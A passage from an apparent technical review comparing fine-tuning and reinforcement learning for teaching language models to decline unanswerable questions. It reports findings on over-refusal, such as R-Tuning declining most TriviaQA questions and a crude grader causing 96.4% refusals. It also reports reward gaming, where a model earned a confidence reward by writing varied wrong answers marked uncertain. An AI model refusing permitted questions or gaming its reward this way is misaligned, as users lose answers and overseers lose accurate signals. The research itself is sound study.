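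This comparison put R-Tuning at a disadvantage in two ways. Wei and colleagues labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a single lucky guess kept the real answer as the training target. The targets for both plain SFT and R-Tuning were also answers without reasoning, which probably taught the models to stop reasoning. On GSM8K, plain SFT cut the share of correct answers from 83.0% to 16.3%, and the R-Tuned model declined 91.3% of the problems. With the three-way reward, the model answered 84.6% correctly.

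SFT on the model's own reasoning is a fairer comparison for the three-way reward. It trains on traces that end in the correct answer, or in "I don't know" for unknown questions, and it kept the GSM8K score at 79.5%. The three-way reward still gave far fewer wrong answers in all four settings. Compared with this kind of SFT, the reward left Llama's accuracy about the same without passages and raised it by 6.7 points with them, but Qwen's accuracy was 3.5 to 5.2 points lower.

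The two-way reward gave the most correct answers in every case and almost no refusals. Reinforcement learning therefore makes a model cautious only if the reward encourages caution.

### Questions unlike those in training

An and Xu compared R-Tuning with training on a reward based on whether the model's answers agree with each other. The model writes an answer and then labels it "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as a refusal. It does this ten times for each training question, and a separate language model groups the answers by meaning. The confidence reward goes to "sure" if at least five answers fall in the same group, and to "unsure" otherwise.

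The model also earns a reward for correct answers. Without that reward, it declined to answer almost every question, because it could earn the confidence reward by writing varied wrong answers and marking them as uncertain.

The models were trained on ParaRel, and the results below are for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The shares of questions answered wrongly and declined are derived from the published scores, assuming that training taught the model no new answers to these questions.

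| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with solved examples | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Prompt that also shows refusals | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| R-Tuning | 26% | 16% | 58% |
| Reward based on the uncertainty of the whole question | 47% | 18% | 34% |
| Reward based on each answer's confidence | 62% | 19% | 19% |

The last method gave about 35 more correct answers per 100 questions than R-Tuning, and four more wrong ones. The prompt with refusals gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the ordinary prompt.

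R-Tuning did better than the confidence reward on the kind of question used in its training. On ParaRel, its combined score for good answers and good refusals was 79.0 for Llama and 82.7 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 74.3 and 76.6 for the confidence reward. The models trained with R-Tuning had learned a rule that worked for familiar kinds of question but made them decline too many others.

The output format may explain part of the difference on TriviaQA. The models trained with rewards wrote an answer before judging it, while the R-Tuned model had to decide straight away. The extra text made generation three to four times slower than with the ordinary prompt.

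### More examples or reinforcement learning

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) first used SFT to train Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 worked examples of answering and declining, then continued with GRPO on mathematics questions, about 30% of which had no answer. For comparison, they replaced GRPO with further SFT on the same questions, using reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and the same number of training iterations.

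Here, an "unanswerable" question is one that lacks a necessary fact or rests on a false premise, not one whose answer the model failed to retain. The last column counts refusals that also correctly explain why the question is unanswerable.

| Training | Answerable, correct | Answerable, declined | Unanswerable, declined | Unanswerable, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
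| None, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| First-stage SFT | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| More SFT | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |

More SFT produced the most correct refusals of unanswerable questions in this comparison, but also the most false refusals of answerable ones. Replacing it with reinforcement learning raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly by 10.1 points and lowered the share of unanswerable questions declined by 10.3 points. If correct answers and correct refusals count equally, the two methods are practically tied when half the questions are unanswerable, and reinforcement learning is the better choice when most are answerable.

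Its lower rate of false refusals comes from the reward, which deducts a point for declining an answerable question. When Liang and colleagues removed that deduction, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions, more than after any of the SFT runs. Their reward, unlike the three-way reward, gives 0 points for a wrong answer to an answerable question, so refusing such a question scores lower than answering it wrongly.

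Putting five examples in the prompt produced more correct refusals than the first stage of SFT. But the same method reduced refusals in Qwen2.5 7B from 47.2% to 45.9%, so a prompt that works for one model needs retesting on others.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt

A model can also learn to decline only when the prompt mentions declining. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, correct answers from one version of Qwen3 4B rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%.

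In a separate run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The model declined none of the unanswerable questions when tested without the instruction.

Without the instruction, the model may never have declined during training, so RL would have had no refusals to reward on those prompts, as with the Granite model on mathematics. SFT doesn't have this problem because it supplies the refusal as a target. Meta's ConfQA models, for instance, were trained with an instruction and still gave far fewer wrong answers without it.

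Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Anyone who cannot control that prompt should test the model without the instruction before relying on its refusals.

### Remembering its own false statements

GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model writes, including the reasoning before the answer. If the model guesses several false facts, rejects them and still finishes with the correct answer, training reinforces the false facts too.

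Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six Qwen and OLMo models with a reward that depended only on the final answer. They collected false statements from rewarded replies and wrote multiple-choice questions that included each false statement as an option. After a model trained on a reply, it chose that reply's false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements about questions outside the training data, the increase was 0.17 points.

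It made almost no difference whether the model had taken the statement back. When "None of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the rate fell from 30.9% to 24.4%.

The effect was stronger for harder questions, which fits the formula for the advantage. With a two-way reward, if a share p of the sampled answers is correct, each correct one has an advantage of

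√((1 − p) / p)

This is about 2.6 if one answer in eight is correct and 0.4 if seven in eight are. A rare correct answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as a correct answer to an easy one, and so are any false statements in its reasoning.

These are changes in multiple-choice answers, and the models' accuracy on new questions still rose. The models also assigned higher probability to the false statements as free text, but Atmakuru and Goyal did not measure how often the models wrote them unprompted.

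A three-way reward might preserve more refusals, but it would still reinforce false reasoning that ends in a correct answer. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the effect by only 0.52 points, though its weight was just 0.001. Checking the reasoning itself takes a lot of resources. When Wang and colleagues tried it, results improved on questions with a reference text but got worse on one test without one.

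### When SFT is the sensible choice

SFT is useful as a first stage when the model rarely produces the behavior that the reward is meant to strengthen. In the *Abstain-R1* experiment, leaving out SFT barely changed the number of refusals but cut correct explanations from 55.1% to 8.5%. But the Granite results on mathematics suggest that the first stage shouldn't make the model too cautious.

SFT may be the only practical option on a small budget. Reinforcement learning has to generate and grade new answers throughout training. Wang and colleagues used 32 A100 data-centre GPUs and graded answers with a 120-billion-parameter model. With SFT, a developer can grade the answers once and inspect the resulting data before training.

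Reinforcement learning also needs a good grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule, the model declined 96.4% of questions and answered none correctly. Fine-tuning on fixed examples is safer when only a crude grader is available.

SFT also suits systems whose questions closely resemble the training data, judging by R-Tuning's scores on ParaRel. If the model normally reasons before answering, the training targets should include reasoning that the model generated itself and that ends in a correct answer or a justified refusal. Training on answers without reasoning can damage the model's other abilities, as it did on GSM8K.
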